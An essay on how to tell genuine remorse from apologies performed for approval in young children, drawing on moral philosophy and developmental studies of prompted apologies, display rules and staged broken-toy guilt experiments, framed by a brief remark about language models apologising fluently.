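# Genuine Remorse and Learned Apology in Children, and What the Difference Means for Training AI

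## What separates remorse from an apology made for approval

Remorse is distress at having wronged or harmed someone, together with a wish to repair the harm and not repeat it. People usually express it by apologising, but they can also apologise without feeling it. Parents, teachers and judges have to tell genuine remorse from performed remorse, which is remorse that someone shows in words or expressions to win approval or leniency, or to end a conflict. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a version of this problem. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, apologise fluently when a user corrects them, but it is far from clear that their words count as an apology.

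A girl running across a nursery knocks over a tower of blocks that a boy, Sam, has spent half the morning building. He cries, a teacher looks up, and the girl says "sorry". One girl, Nora, might say it because Sam is crying over something she ruined. Another, Ida, might say it because the teacher has looked up and she has found that the word makes teachers look away again. An onlooker would see and hear the same thing in both cases.

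The difference may show when the circumstances change. If the teacher leaves the room, Nora still has a reason to apologize, but Ida does not. If Sam's mother has already taken him home, he cannot forgive anyone. Nora may still be unhappy and start picking up the blocks, while Ida no longer has a problem to solve. And if rebuilding the tower would use up all of outdoor play, Ida has no reason to do it, because saying sorry has already got her what she wanted.

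None of these changes is conclusive by itself. Nora might be too frightened to say anything unless an adult prompts her. She might decide that a whole playtime is too much, which would suggest that her remorse is weak but not that it is fake. Ida might rebuild the tower just because she likes blocks.

### What each emotion is about

Several emotions could lie behind either girl's "sorry", and they differ mainly in what they are about. Regret is about an outcome. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1981), the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes the basic thought of regret as "how much better if it had been otherwise". Anyone who knows of an event can think this about it, so the teacher can regret that the tower fell. Williams also describes a narrower kind, agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own past actions. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no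 fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who was comforted too easily.

Williams also offers a test. Suppose insurance has already compensated the victim, with premiums someone else paid. If learning this would end the agent's unease, the agent was treating the harm as a loss for someone to cover, much as an outsider might. In the nursery, the equivalent is the teacher rebuilding the tower while the children are at lunch. Ida then has nothing left to worry about, but Nora may be glad and still want to do something for Sam herself. Williams allows for this, since an action can have some reparative meaning even when it compensates for nothing.

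Sympathy is concern for someone in distress, whoever caused it. A third child who only watched can feel as much sympathy as Nora does.

Guilt is the painful sense of having done wrong. It focuses on the act, and it is the term most psychologists use for what they measure in children. In *Blame, deserved guilt, and harms to standing*, Björnsson (2022) describes it as a bad feeling that prompts people to accept the victim's anger as justified and to set things right. Shame is the painful sense of being a bad or lesser person, often through the eyes of others. In the doctoral thesis *The Role of Shame and Remorse in the Moral Development of Children*, Syiem (2024) follows the philosopher Fredrik Westerlund in tying shame to the desire for affirmation, and warns that a child who acts from shame risks attending only to how she appears. One of Syiem's examples is Uli, a boy in Erich Kästner's novel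 *The Flying Classroom*, whose shame at his lack of courage drives him to do something rash and dangerous.

Remorse is about the person wronged, seen as someone *I* have wronged. That makes it similar to guilt, and philosophers disagree about how to distinguish the two. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, which starts from the memoir of a driver in a fatal accident, treats agent-regret as a kind of guilt. The philosopher Raimond Gaita, in *Good and Evil* (2004), treats guilt feelings as remorse, and admits that he is simplifying a little.

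One of these disputes applies directly to young children. Williams elsewhere describes guilt as fear at the anger of an internalised figure, a "victim or enforcer". Cordner (2007), in *Guilt, remorse and victims*, objects that this account leaves out remorse, the most important way in which guilt is about victims. Suppose that Ida, when she is a little older, internalises the teacher's standard, meaning that it now guides her even when nobody enforces it. She will say sorry in an empty room, and feel bad until she does. Taking the teacher away would no longer distinguish her from Nora, although she may still be troubled by an imagined scolding from the teacher.

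Remorse can also exist without regret about the outcome. *Evil* (2023), a blog essay on Gaita's book, gives an example from its writer's life. The writer has never regretted getting divorced, because it was good for both people, but feels lasting remorse for the pain caused along the way.

### What an apology does

Saying "I apologise" is an act, much like saying "I promise". A person who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised, and Ida has likewise apologised to Sam. Her apology expresses remorse by convention, whether or not she feels any, roughly as a signature expresses consent.

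According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers increasingly agree that in an authentic apology the speaker acknowledges that the thing happened and was wrong, takes responsibility, expresses regret and remorse, and declares an intention not to do it again. Helmreich (2013), in *More than Words*, doubts that an apology is mainly an expression of feeling, because a victim may already know everything about how the offender feels and still be right to demand one. In Helmreich's account, the offender takes a stance by treating the victim as someone she had a duty not to wrong and committing herself to go on treating him that way. Sincerity then depends more on commitments and dispositions to act than on emotions, and Helmreich accepts that countries and companies, which feel nothing, can therefore apologise sincerely.

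The word "sorry" also causes confusion because it can express sympathy without accepting blame. Nick Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, complains that some researchers count every "sorry" as an apology, even "I'm sorry your grandmother passed away". Listeners seem to notice the difference when money is at stake. Smith reports an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt in which people considered an offer to settle an injury claim. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept, compared with 35% when the apology expressed only sympathy and 73% when it also took responsibility.

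It takes little effort, though, to accept responsibility in words. Smith also cites a 2009 study from Nottingham of dissatisfied customers, in which 45% withdrew their complaints after receiving an electronic apology and 23% did so for a cash payment. The apologies were routine ones, of the kind firms employ staff to write. If a routine apology can placate more people than money does, a child who has learned to say "sorry" for its effect has learned something true about how people respond.

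Smith's own standard, the categorical apology, is far more demanding. He presents it as an ideal against which to compare real apologies. An early version, in *The categorical apology* (2005), had nine elements, and by 2013 there were twelve. The right-hand column below sorts them by how easily an onlooker could verify them, which Smith does not do.

| Element | In the nursery | When an onlooker can check it |
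|---|---|---|
| Agreed factual record | "I was running and I kicked your tower," and Sam agrees | At once, apart from what she meant to do |
| Acceptance of blame | "It was my fault," as opposed to "I'm sad it fell" | At once |
| Standing | She speaks for herself; no parent does it for her | At once |
| Each harm identified | The tower, and also the lost morning | At once |
| Principles identified | People should take care around other people's things | At once |
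| Commitment to those principles | She holds to them and accepts that Sam is right to be upset | The words at once, the commitment later |
| Victim as a moral equal | She listens to Sam and answers him | Partly at once, partly later |
| Categorical regret | She believes she did wrong and wishes she could undo it | Never directly |
| Delivery | She tells Sam, and not only the teacher | At once |
| Reform and redress | She rebuilds, and stops charging through other people's games | Only later |
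| Intention | She speaks for Sam's sake and not purely for her own | Never directly |
| Emotion | She feels sorrow and guilt, and sympathy for Sam | Never directly |

An adult could coach a child through every row that an onlooker can check at once. Nora and Ida differ in the rows that nobody can check directly. The list is still useful for catching evasions such as "mistakes were made", which a review of Smith's book *I Was Wrong* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions as familiar from public life. But it grades apologies, and a poor grade is weak evidence about remorse, particularly in young children. No four-year-old will state the principle she has breached. Nora's one-word apology fails most of the list, but she means it. Smith says that an apology can fall short of the ideal without being insincere.

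### Feeling, recognition or conduct

On the simplest account, Nora's remorse is genuine because she feels real pain that Ida doesn't. Nora's stomach turns when she sees the blocks on the floor.

However, a child can feel real pain without remorse. Suppose Ida bursts into tears because the teacher is cross with her. Her distress is real, but none of it is for Sam. Williams's lorry driver is a harder case, since his distress does concern the child he hit. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, retells the story with a driver who is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed, but whom we would still expect to feel something like self-reproach. Williams limits remorse to voluntary acts, so he would not call the driver's pain remorse, however intense it was. Gaita disagrees, and thinks people can feel remorse without believing they were to blame. Pain also comes and goes. By the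 afternoon Nora may be absorbed in rebuilding and feel little pain, but it would be odd to say that her remorse had lapsed. A defender of the feeling account can reply that only pain at having wronged Sam counts. That seems correct, but it makes remorse depend mostly on what the child understands.

For Gaita, remorse is a "pained, bewildered realisation" of what it means to wrong someone, and he denies that it is a mere feeling or attitude. His central example is a Dutchwoman who sheltered three Jews during the war. She ordered them to leave because she was involved in a plot to kill Hitler, and their discovery would have wrecked it. Within days all three were dead. She said she hated Hitler most for making a "murderess" of her.

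Gaita uses such cases against moral theories that put rules at the centre. If a murderer were horrified only at having become someone who broke a certain principle, he argues, her horror would leave out the man she killed. He has to haunt her as the particular person he was. Similarly, a child who is upset because she broke the rule about running indoors is not yet upset about Sam. Gaita also says that remorse can be corrupted into self-abasement or morbidity, and that every such corruption is marked by self-absorption. Some critics conclude from this that repair is the healthy response and remorse an indulgence. Gaita answers that remorse without serious concern for repair, where repair is possible, is already corrupt, and that repair has to address the wrong as well as the damage.

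The hardest counterexample to the recognition account is a person who sees the victim clearly and enjoys hurting them. *Evil* raises this case in discussing hatred. A torturer relies on the victim's humanity, because a human being can dread what is coming. In the nursery, the equivalent is a child who kicks the tower *because* she knows how much Sam loves it, and who may understand his feelings better than Nora does.

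Gaita can reply that nobody grasps a moral claim without responding to it seriously, so the hater knows that Sam will suffer but has not taken in that hurting him is a wrong. This saves the account, but recognition now includes being moved, so an observer can no longer establish that a child has it by finding out what she knows. Knowing the facts is certainly not enough. TimesLIVE's *Before forgiveness there must come remorse and apologies* (2014) describes South African perpetrators who gave a complete list of their deeds, done under orders, because others wanted full disclosure. The article names Eugene de Kock, a police commander under apartheid, as one of the very few who went further.

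A more practical account holds that remorse is genuine if, over time, the person makes amends and changes. An essay in Azure similarly describes the repentant person as someone who alters the part of his personality that led him to do wrong. Smith criticizes Robbennolt's experiment on these grounds. In its example of a full apology, someone admitted causing an accident by going too fast and not looking ahead, but said nothing about the future. That person could offer no redress, repeat the offence the next day, and still have given a "full" apology by that definition.

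Other people can see conduct, but it can mislead in both directions. Ida may never knock over another tower simply because she dislikes being told off. Nora may be unable to make amends to Sam because her family moves away that evening. Williams discusses cases of this kind, in which a person is left with only the desire to make reparation and the painful knowledge that nothing can come of it. People who feel remorse also relapse. In *Evil*, the writer admits to falling back, in a second marriage, into harmful habits not very different from those of the first, and doubts that remorse often transforms anyone in a single moment. A defender of conduct as the test might say that what counts is how someone is disposed to act across many situations, including those that are unobserved or require sacrifice. That account is better, and it brings back the three changes to the nursery scene, but it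 still cannot exclude the child who imagines her teacher's reaction even when the teacher is absent.

No single account of remorse is enough. The child's pain has to be about Sam, and understanding what happened to Sam amounts to remorse only if it hurts and moves the child to make amends. Other people can examine only what the child does to make amends, so conduct deserves the most weight as evidence, even though remorse does not consist of conduct.

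### Wanting to be forgiven

Real children seldom divide as neatly as Nora and Ida. Nora probably also wants Sam to play with her again and the teacher not to be cross, but neither wish makes her remorse false. Björnsson observes that guilty people see setting things right as the only unproblematic way to ease their pain, so a remorseful apology nearly always benefits the speaker too. Smith's requirement about intentions allows for this, since it excludes only apologies with *purely* self-serving aims.

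Wanting to be forgiven can be part of remorse, provided that the child wants forgiveness from the person she wronged, for what she did. Suppose Sam forgives Nora because he wrongly believes that another child pushed her into the tower. If she wants forgiveness for what she did, she has not received it, and she has a reason to correct him even though she may lose his friendship. A child who only wanted the trouble to end would keep quiet.

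A child can have two motives for apologising, each strong enough on its own. Nora would have said sorry to Sam with no one else watching, and she would also have said it to placate the teacher if she had felt nothing. Her remorse is real, but her apology is no evidence of it, because she would have apologised in front of the teacher anyway. Colleen Murphy, in a review of *Justice Through Apologies*, Smith's later book on the law, sees the same difficulty in his proposal to shorten sentences for offenders who apologise voluntarily. Offenders who face a longer sentence if they stay silent may feel heavy pressure to apologise even if their outlook hasn't changed. An offender under that pressure can still be remorseful, but his apology gives others no reason to believe that he is.

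## How children learn the words and expressions of apology

Children hear apologies well before they make them. Ely and Gleason (2006), in *Iʼm sorry I said that*, analysed recordings of nine children, aged from one year two months to six years one month, talking with their parents. The children rarely used apology words before they turned two. They heard these words mainly when someone apologised to them, and less often when people talked about apologising. So before anyone expected Nora and Ida to apologise, their parents had probably apologised to them many times, for instance for bumping them with a door or taking a cup away too soon.

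Some parents also apologise on a baby's behalf. Burdelski (2014), in *言語社会化の過程* ("The Process of Language Socialisation"), analysed scenes from two of the 17 Japanese families that a Kyoto University project filmed from pregnancy until the child was about three. In one scene a ten-month-old boy, Hayato, sits on his father's lap and pulls the hair of his sister Yui, who is nearly three. The father pulls Hayato's hand away and tells him not to. He tells Yui it must have hurt and says sorry to her himself. Then he tells her that Hayato is saying sorry too, although Hayato has said nothing. He asks Yui to forgive her brother, gets no answer, asks twice more if it's all right, and tickles her until she smiles.

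Burdelski analyses the scene using the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between three speaker roles. The animator speaks the words, the author chooses them, and the principal holds the position they express. Usually one person fills all three roles, but a newsreader or an interpreter is mainly an animator. Hayato's father animates the apology and presents the baby as the one responsible for it. A few years later, the child becomes the animator and says words the parent has chosen. Nora and Ida are both animators when they say "sorry" to Sam, but only Nora is also the principal.

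### Being told what to say

In Burdelski's recordings, parents mostly spoke for infants under one and prompted children of two and over. A prompted apology is one that a child gives after an adult suggests it, and the child may give it willingly. In an earlier study of seven children in western Japan, aged between one year ten months and two and a half, Burdelski found that parents prompted polite phrases about eight times an hour. They prompted thanks most often, and apologies less often than greetings or the phrases that go with requests. That might explain why a Japanese researcher who followed one girl's early speech recorded *gomen ne* ("sorry") at around two, slightly later than "good morning" or "bye-bye".

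In over 95% of the prompts that Burdelski recorded, parents gave the child the words to repeat, rather than ordering her to apologise, asking "what do you say?", or starting the phrase for her to finish. To comply, a two-year-old only has to copy a short phrase, which she can do without working out what went wrong.

Adults can also leave more of the apology to the child. Joyer's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Examining Children's Apologies in the Preschool Classroom*, contrasts telling a boy to say sorry to his brother with asking him how he could show that he feels bad. Joyer prefers the question because it lets the boy decide what to do. But an adult who asks it is still telling him what he is supposed to feel.

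The Japanese parents prompted apologies even to a stone and an unborn baby. One two-year-old had put a stone in his mouth, and when his mother told him to take it out, he threw it hard at the ground. She told him the stone was saying "ouch" and asked if he could say sorry to it. Three-year-old Shota refused to tell his unborn sibling about the toy railway he had built. His mother, nine months pregnant, warned him that the baby might not want to ride the train if he was so mean. Then she touched her belly and told him what to say. He leaned towards it and said *gomen ne*, drawing out the last vowel. When she asked what the baby was saying, he said it would ride the train.

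In a third scene, a boy of three and a half stepped backwards in a park and squashed a worm. His father laughed and his mother ran off squealing, then both told him to apologise to it. He said no. His father said the worm was in pain and would feel better if he said sorry. His mother called it a poor thing and offered the words again. Finally his father told him to just say it, but the boy never did.

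Burdelski interprets scenes like these as lessons in consideration for others. In two of the three, the parents described the victim's pain before asking for the word, which supports this reading because the child at least heard "sorry" in connection with a hurt. But a stone cannot be hurt or comforted, so a child who apologises to one is practising the form of an apology with nobody to receive it. Burdelski's close qualitative analysis of two families can show how parents teach the phrase, but it does not measure whether the children became more considerate.

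If the boy in the park had eventually given in, he would have made a coerced apology, one that a reluctant child gives only because an adult insists. Children notice the difference between coerced and willing apologies at least by the age of seven to nine. In interviews for *Say You're Sorry* (Smith, Anderson and Straussberger, 2018), children of that age thought that a coerced apology did less than a willing one to mend the victim's feelings.

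### What parents want an apology for

The psychologist Craig Smith (not the philosopher Nick Smith, who proposed the categorical apology) has also surveyed parents about prompting apologies. *When and why parents prompt their children to apologize* (Craig Smith, Noh, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) covered 483 American parents of children aged three to ten. Most were mothers, and the researchers recruited them all through online parenting groups. The parents imagined their child doing various things wrong, then rated how likely they would be to prompt an apology and how important it was for the child to learn to apologise in such situations. They also answered questions about their general approach to parenting. The researchers measured the parents' tendency to give answers that made them look good and corrected for it statistically.

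Craig Smith reports parents' views on apologies in *Should parents ask their children to apologise*, an article for The Conversation. About 96% of parents thought it important that children learn to apologise after upsetting someone on purpose, and 88% thought so even when the child did it by mistake. If a child accidentally broke another child's toy and didn't apologise unprompted, 88% said they would typically prompt an apology. Fewer than 5% agreed that apologies are empty words.

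Parents cared most about moral transgressions, such as hurting someone or stealing, and less about breaches of convention, such as interrupting a conversation or breaking the rules of a game. This pattern held across parenting styles, although permissive parents, who are warm but make few demands, were the least likely to prompt an apology. After accidents, parents were especially likely to prompt one if the victim was another child rather than the parent. Craig Smith suggests that parents see an apology as a quick way to stop a rift between children from lasting.

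The researchers call this an outcome bias, since parents seemed to respond more to the damage than to the child's intentions. A child may learn from this something like Williams's agent-regret, that she has a special connection to harm she caused, even by accident, and owes the other person some response. Or she may learn that people say "sorry" when somebody is crying. The parents' stated reasons favour the first interpretation, because after moral transgressions they mostly wanted the child to take responsibility, and they also mentioned empathy and teaching about harm. But they mentioned making others feel better and clearing up confusing situations too, and an apology can do both without remorse.

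These answers describe what parents expect to do in imagined cases, and people who join parenting discussion groups may think about such things more than most. Goodwin and Lloyd (2020), in *The face of noncompliance in family interaction*, studied real disputes between parents and children in middle-class families in Los Angeles and poorer ones in Naples. When parents asked for an apology, an explanation or simple obedience, the children had many ways to stall, question the demand or openly defy it. According to Aronsson (2020), in *Micro dramas and morality-in-interaction*, a commentary on this and related studies, the Los Angeles mother tried to get an apology or a show of remorse, while the Neapolitan mother wanted the child to account for herself and drew her into a lively improvised argument.

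### Apologising without a prompt

As the children in Ely and Gleason's recordings grew older, their parents prompted fewer apologies directly and more of them indirectly. A parent who once said "say you're sorry" may later need only to hint that an apology is due. According to Joyer's review of the research, children begin to apologise unprompted in suitable situations between the ages of two and three. By the age of four, the children in Ely and Gleason's study were apologising about as often as their mothers.

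Siblings apologise to each other more often as they get older, and children at home prefer apologies that no adult has prompted. Joyer cites *Young children's apologies to their siblings* (Schleien, Ross and Ross, 2010) for both findings.

Ely and Gleason also found that children's apologies become more elaborate with age. In the sentence in their title, for example, the speaker names what she is sorry for, which a bare "sorry" leaves out. Kampf and Blum-Kulka (2007), in *Do children apologize to each other*, collected 57 apologies and similar episodes from the natural conversation of Israeli children, and found that those aged four to six already used a wide range of strategies for apologizing. In Goffman's terms, a child who can do this has become the author of her apologies as well as the animator. This is progress in language and means that she has some idea of which act the apology is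 for, but she could still compose a good apology without meaning it.

Children who can apologise also do not always do so, though they have many occasions to. Joyer cites an observational study of 400 children aged two to four, in which 90% got into a conflict with another child during one or two five-minute periods. Yet when Spivak (2016) examined 541 conflicts among elementary-school pupils, only 18 included an apology. Interactions after those 18 tended to be more peaceful, but this may be because children who are already calming down are more likely to apologise.

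Part of the explanation may be that researchers have mostly listened for apology words. Joyer observed three- to five-year-olds in two preschool classrooms, counting gestures and expressions of apology as well as speech, and found that the children apologized nonverbally significantly more often. Nora might look stricken and hand Sam a block without saying anything, and a researcher who counted only words would record no apology. Nonverbal apologies are also harder to identify, because a frown or an averted gaze can mean more things than "sorry" can.

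Joyer also found a gap between children's ideas about apologies and how they behaved after a quarrel. One reason may be that children are calm in an interview, but a child who has just fought over a toy is upset and has trouble thinking through what she knows she should do. In the same classrooms, children who apologised in words were better liked by the other children. This is only a correlation, so apologising may make a child popular, or a child with friends may have more reason to apologise to them.

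### Apologies that teachers arrange

Adults who step into a quarrel at school often take the children through a set procedure. *Learning to apologize* (2018), a study of children aged one to four in a Swedish preschool, describes three steps. The teachers establish what caused the conflict, point out the moral rule, and have a child apologize in both words and gestures. The gesture can be a hug, so a sign of affection may be as much a response to instruction as the words are.

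The children in this preschool then brought apologies into their pretend play, where they took moral positions of their own and also used the ritual to get support for what they wanted. This suggests they understood apologies, because a child has to know what an apology does before she can put one into a game. Their play also shows that children of four or younger can already use an apology as a tool.

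Older children can act sorry while making it plain that they don't mean it. For *Subversive compliance and embodiment in remedial interchanges*, Cekaite (2020) spent a year in a first-grade class of seven-year-olds in Sweden and recorded 70 hours of video. In the episode Cekaite follows most closely, several children play with scissors and pretend to cut each other's hair. The teacher orders a boy called Hamid to his desk and tells him he could hurt somebody. He says quietly that he isn't cutting. When she repeats the warning, he looks down with a serious face and says "I know".

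The teacher goes on to ask what would happen if the scissors went into someone's eye. Hamid and another boy answer that the person would die, and she has to correct them. Cekaite found that in exchanges like this one, the teachers wanted small, subdued signs that a child accepted the blame. The children sometimes used exaggerated words and gestures when a nod would have been enough. At other times they cried and smiled at once, or let a smile show through a solemn expression. The teachers responded by explaining how a child who felt real remorse ought to look.

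Aronsson calls such responses "staged performances of remorse or compliance" and notes that they are hard to deal with. A child who says the right thing with the wrong expression has not openly refused, so the teacher has no clear offence to object to. Cekaite treats the mismatch as resistance, but in any one case it could also be nerves, since people sometimes smile involuntarily when they are told off. Either way, a child who learns from a teacher exactly how remorse should look can give a more convincing performance next time.

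Mediation can also fail openly. Aronsson summarises a study by Evaldsson and Melander Bowden in which a girl, Maria, complains to a teacher that her classmate Sebastian has been mean. When the teacher asks Sebastian to apologise, he replies that Maria should apologise first, for telling on him. Maria, who doesn't have the teacher's backing, refuses to answer and walks out. Sebastian evidently knows what an apology is and when people owe one, but he disagrees about who owes it here, and prompting him to say sorry doesn't address that disagreement.

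### Learning which feelings to show

Hamid's classmates could play with their expressions because they knew which ones the teacher expected. Psychologists call expectations about which feelings people should show, and when, display rules. A familiar example is that a child should look pleased with a present even if she doesn't like it.

The psychologist Carolyn Saarni introduced the disappointing-gift task in 1984. An adult gives a child an unattractive present while a camera records her reaction. Researchers can then compare her expression with the one she had when she received a present she wanted. Nobody tells the child to hide her disappointment, so any smile is unprompted.

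Cole (1986), in *Children's Spontaneous Control of Facial Expression*, used this kind of experiment in two studies of children aged three to nine. The children tried to hide negative feelings behind positive expressions, and girls did so more than boys. Age affected whether the children spontaneously mentioned controlling their expressions, but not the expressions themselves, so some children may manage their faces before they can explain that they are doing it. Researchers still disagree about the effect of age, because Saarni and several others have reported that children get better at the task as they grow. Self-control also seems to matter, since children who are good at holding back a first impulse look about as happy with a bad present as with a good one.

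Where a child grew up also affects how much feeling shows on her face. An article from SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a comparison in which Chinese preschoolers showed less disappointment on their faces than other children, yet were more likely to say they had felt bad. One possible reason is that Chinese culture values emotional control and these children had already learned to hide disappointment. An adult who judged only by their faces would have underestimated their feelings. Adults could make the same mistake about remorse if a child has learned to keep still when an adult is angry with her.

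Performing remorse takes a slightly different skill from covering disappointment with a smile. Ida has to look unhappy when she isn't, or at least stop herself from looking cheerful, which is the opposite of what the gift task involves. The task establishes that young children can separate what they show from what they feel, but it doesn't directly measure how well a four-year-old can fake being sorry.

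A study by Gnepp and Hess (1986), which Macmillan summarises in a psychology textbook, gives some reason to doubt that small children do this with much calculation. Schoolchildren heard stories and predicted what the characters would say and what their faces would show. Their knowledge of display rules grew between first and fifth grade and then levelled off. They understood the rules for speech better than those for faces, which fits how adults teach apology, by supplying words. They also understood rules that protect another person's feelings better than rules that serve the speaker's interests. If the same is true of how children behave, a young child may learn to look sorry for Sam's sake before she learns to do it to escape trouble. Besides Nora and Ida, there could then be a third child, who feels no remorse and puts on a sorry face out of kindness.

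### Why an unprompted apology can have either motive

Researchers call an apology spontaneous when no adult suggested it just then, though an adult may still have been present. Ely and Gleason studied conversation between parents and children, so a parent was there to hear, and in a classroom the teacher is seldom far away. The child has also had years of prompting by the time she apologises unasked. She may have come to care about the people she hurts, or she may equally have noticed that she will have to apologise anyway and that offering an apology is less unpleasant than having an adult demand it. In either case, she would need fewer direct prompts as she got older.

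A prompted apology is just as ambiguous. The child may have been sorry already but too shy or upset to say so, or she may just want to get back to her game. A refusal is no easier to interpret. The boy who wouldn't apologise to the worm may have felt nothing for it, felt terrible and not wanted to talk about it, or thought that apologising to a dead worm was silly.

An apology that a child learned by repeating after a parent can still be sincere. Craig Smith compares it with the "I do" of a wedding, which people mean even though it is entirely scripted. Everyone learns the words for feelings from other people, and Nora and Ida learned "sorry" from the same prompts, so how they learned the word doesn't distinguish Nora's apology from Ida's.

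Better evidence would come from what children do when adults are not directing them. A researcher could keep filming after the teacher has gone, or record whether a child returns to the victim later with no one watching. Even then, the child may be following a rule she has internalised, and how adults correct her affects whether she comes to follow it unobserved. An unprompted "sorry" in front of a teacher is weak evidence of remorse, because a child may have other reasons to say it. Ida may well stop needing prompts before Nora does, since Ida has more to gain from saying "sorry" before the teacher reaches the blocks.

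## When children begin to feel guilt, and how researchers test for it

Two-year-olds have few words for saying they are sorry, and older children may say it without meaning it. Psychologists who study early guilt therefore watch what children do after they have damaged something or hurt someone. Real accidents are hard to catch on film and each one is different, so since the 1990s researchers have staged them.

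### Staged mishaps

In the best-known version, an adult leaves a child with a treasured toy that researchers have rigged to fall apart. In *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood* (2023), Nikolić, Brummelman and colleagues did this with a teddy bear and 98 children aged two to five in the Netherlands. The experimenter told each child that Teddy was her favourite toy from childhood, fixed him to the wall with Velcro, asked the child to be careful with him and left the room. When the child pulled Teddy off the wall to play, his arm and leg came off.

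About two minutes later the experimenter came back, looked at the bear with a neutral face and asked what had happened to him. She then asked why he had come apart and said he was her favourite bear, leaving about 15 seconds between remarks so the child could respond. Finally she told the child she had forgotten Teddy was already broken, went out, and returned with an identical bear in one piece. One of the child's parents sat across the room throughout, filling in questionnaires and trying not to react.

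Researchers then code the video by recording how often or for how long the child does each thing on a list. Nikolić and colleagues counted it as guilt when a child tried to repair Teddy, expressed concern for the experimenter or comforted her. They counted it as "shame-like avoidance" when a child was slow to speak and seldom took responsibility, or turned their eyes, head or body away. This follows the usual distinction, in which guilt is feeling bad about an act and leads a child to try to put it right, while shame is feeling bad about oneself and leads a child to hide. The researchers wrote "shame-like" because a frightened child might do the same things.

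In one of the first broken-toy studies, in 1993, Barrett, Zahn-Waxler and Cole called the two kinds of children amenders and avoiders. Researchers have since seen both patterns at 18 months, according to a review by Nikolić and Hepach (2026), *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*. Nikolić and Hepach also explain that researchers rely so much on repair because guilt, unlike sadness and anger, does not seem to have a recognisable facial expression.

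Researchers disagree about what some signs mean. *The Autonomic Signature of Guilt in Children*, which used heat-sensitive cameras as well as ordinary coding, treats looking away as a sign of distress that comes with guilt. Nikolić and colleagues would have counted it as a sign of shame. Of the 14 children in the thermal study, three avoided the adult's gaze before the mishap and ten did afterwards, while 12 tried to mend the toy. At least eight must have done both after the mishap, so a child can be an amender and an avoider within the same few minutes.

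The reactions do at least seem to reflect something lasting about a child. In *Guilt in young children*, Kochanska, Gross and colleagues (2002) led 106 children to believe they had damaged valuable objects, in two sessions at each of three ages (22, 33 and 45 months). Children who reacted strongly in one session tended to do so in the other, and again at later ages. Their mothers' descriptions agreed modestly with the researchers' observations. Children who had shown more guilt were less likely to break rules at 56 months.

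Most signs of guilt weakened as the children grew older, but bodily tension increased. Children who were more fearful in other situations, such as mildly frightening tests, also showed more guilt. Kochanska and colleagues argue that a fearful temperament makes a child prone to guilt, which then holds her back from breaking rules. But the mishaps may also have partly measured fear. A child who dreads an adult's anger would tense up beside a broken toy at two and would probably also keep the rules at four.

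Nikolić and colleagues then looked at how readily the children helped the experimenter. She dropped a roll of tape while hanging up a poster and, in another task, shivered near a blanket, giving increasingly obvious hints until the child helped. Children who had been slow to talk about Teddy or to take responsibility for him were slower to help. Guilt was more weakly linked to helping. It did not predict helping across the whole sample, and the link was significant only when the researchers modelled the younger and older children as two groups.

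They also had no usable data on guilt and shame for 32 of the 98 children. Most of these children had never broken the bear or had gone home early, but two had already repaired it before the experimenter came back. The researchers had to leave these two out because the rest of the scene depended on a broken bear. Yet even with a parent in the room, a child who starts a repair before the owner knows about the damage gives better evidence of guilt than one who starts after she has asked about it twice.

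### Telling guilt from sympathy

*The prosocial functions of early social emotions* (Vaish, 2018) divides guilt into two components, concern for the victim and awareness of having caused the harm. Either alone could lead a child to mend a stranger's broken toy. One child may help because the owner is upset, and would have helped no matter who broke it. Another may want to undo the damage because she caused it, without caring about the owner. The early broken-toy studies lacked the comparison groups needed to distinguish these children from one who felt guilty.

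Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016), in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, added those groups. They tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds, varying whether the child or an adult caused a mishap and whether it harmed anyone. In the harmful version, as Nikolić and Hepach describe it, the child accidentally broke another person's block tower or saw an adult break it. Children moved only by sympathy should repair the tower just as much whoever knocked it down, and children who only want to undo their own accidents should repair it just as much whether or not anyone minded. If guilt adds a motive of its own, children should repair most when they caused the mishap and it harmed someone.

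The three-year-olds repaired more when they had caused the harm themselves. The two-year-olds repaired more whenever someone suffered harm, no matter who had caused it, which is what sympathy predicts. *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood*, Vaish's overview of this research, reports that the children's looking behaviour showed both age groups kept track of who had caused the mishap and whether it had done any harm. At two, knowing who was responsible did not yet affect how much they tried to repair.

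This is good evidence that, by the age of three, having caused a harm gives a child an extra reason to repair it. It is weaker evidence that the reason is guilt, because the situation in which the child caused the harm is also the only one of the four in which anyone has reason to be angry with her. A child who rebuilds a tower to stop its owner being angry would try hardest in the same situation as a child who feels guilty. Vaish concedes that the experiments did not measure guilt directly, and refers to "guilt (or something close to it)".

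### What happens when someone else helps

Researchers can also find out what a child wants by having someone else do the job for her and seeing whether she is satisfied. Small children cannot reliably say whether they are, so researchers have measured their pupils, which widen when a person is aroused, even if the light stays the same. This change is involuntary and does not depend on how well a child can talk.

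Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, tested 36 two-year-olds. Each child sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden house with a screen in its window, and saw a film that looked like a view of the room inside. The film showed a man dropping either his crayon while drawing or the last can he was stacking, then reaching for it and looking mildly distressed. The screen then showed a neutral picture of coloured bubbles while a device below the window measured the child's pupils.

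Next the parent carried the child into the house, where the same man sat reaching for the same object. In one group, parents let their children go, and 10 of the 12 children picked up the object for him on both trials. In a second group, parents held the children back and nobody helped him. In a third, parents held them back while another adult picked the object up. Then the children returned to the window and saw the bubbles again, and the researchers measured their pupils a second time.

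When nobody had helped, the children's pupils were on average 11% wider than at the first measurement. They were only 4% wider when help had been given, whether by the child or by the other adult. Hepach and colleagues used this result to argue against the idea that toddlers help to get credit. A child who wanted credit would still have been aroused after another person had taken her chance to earn it. The two-year-olds seemed to want the man to have his crayon, no matter who gave it to him.

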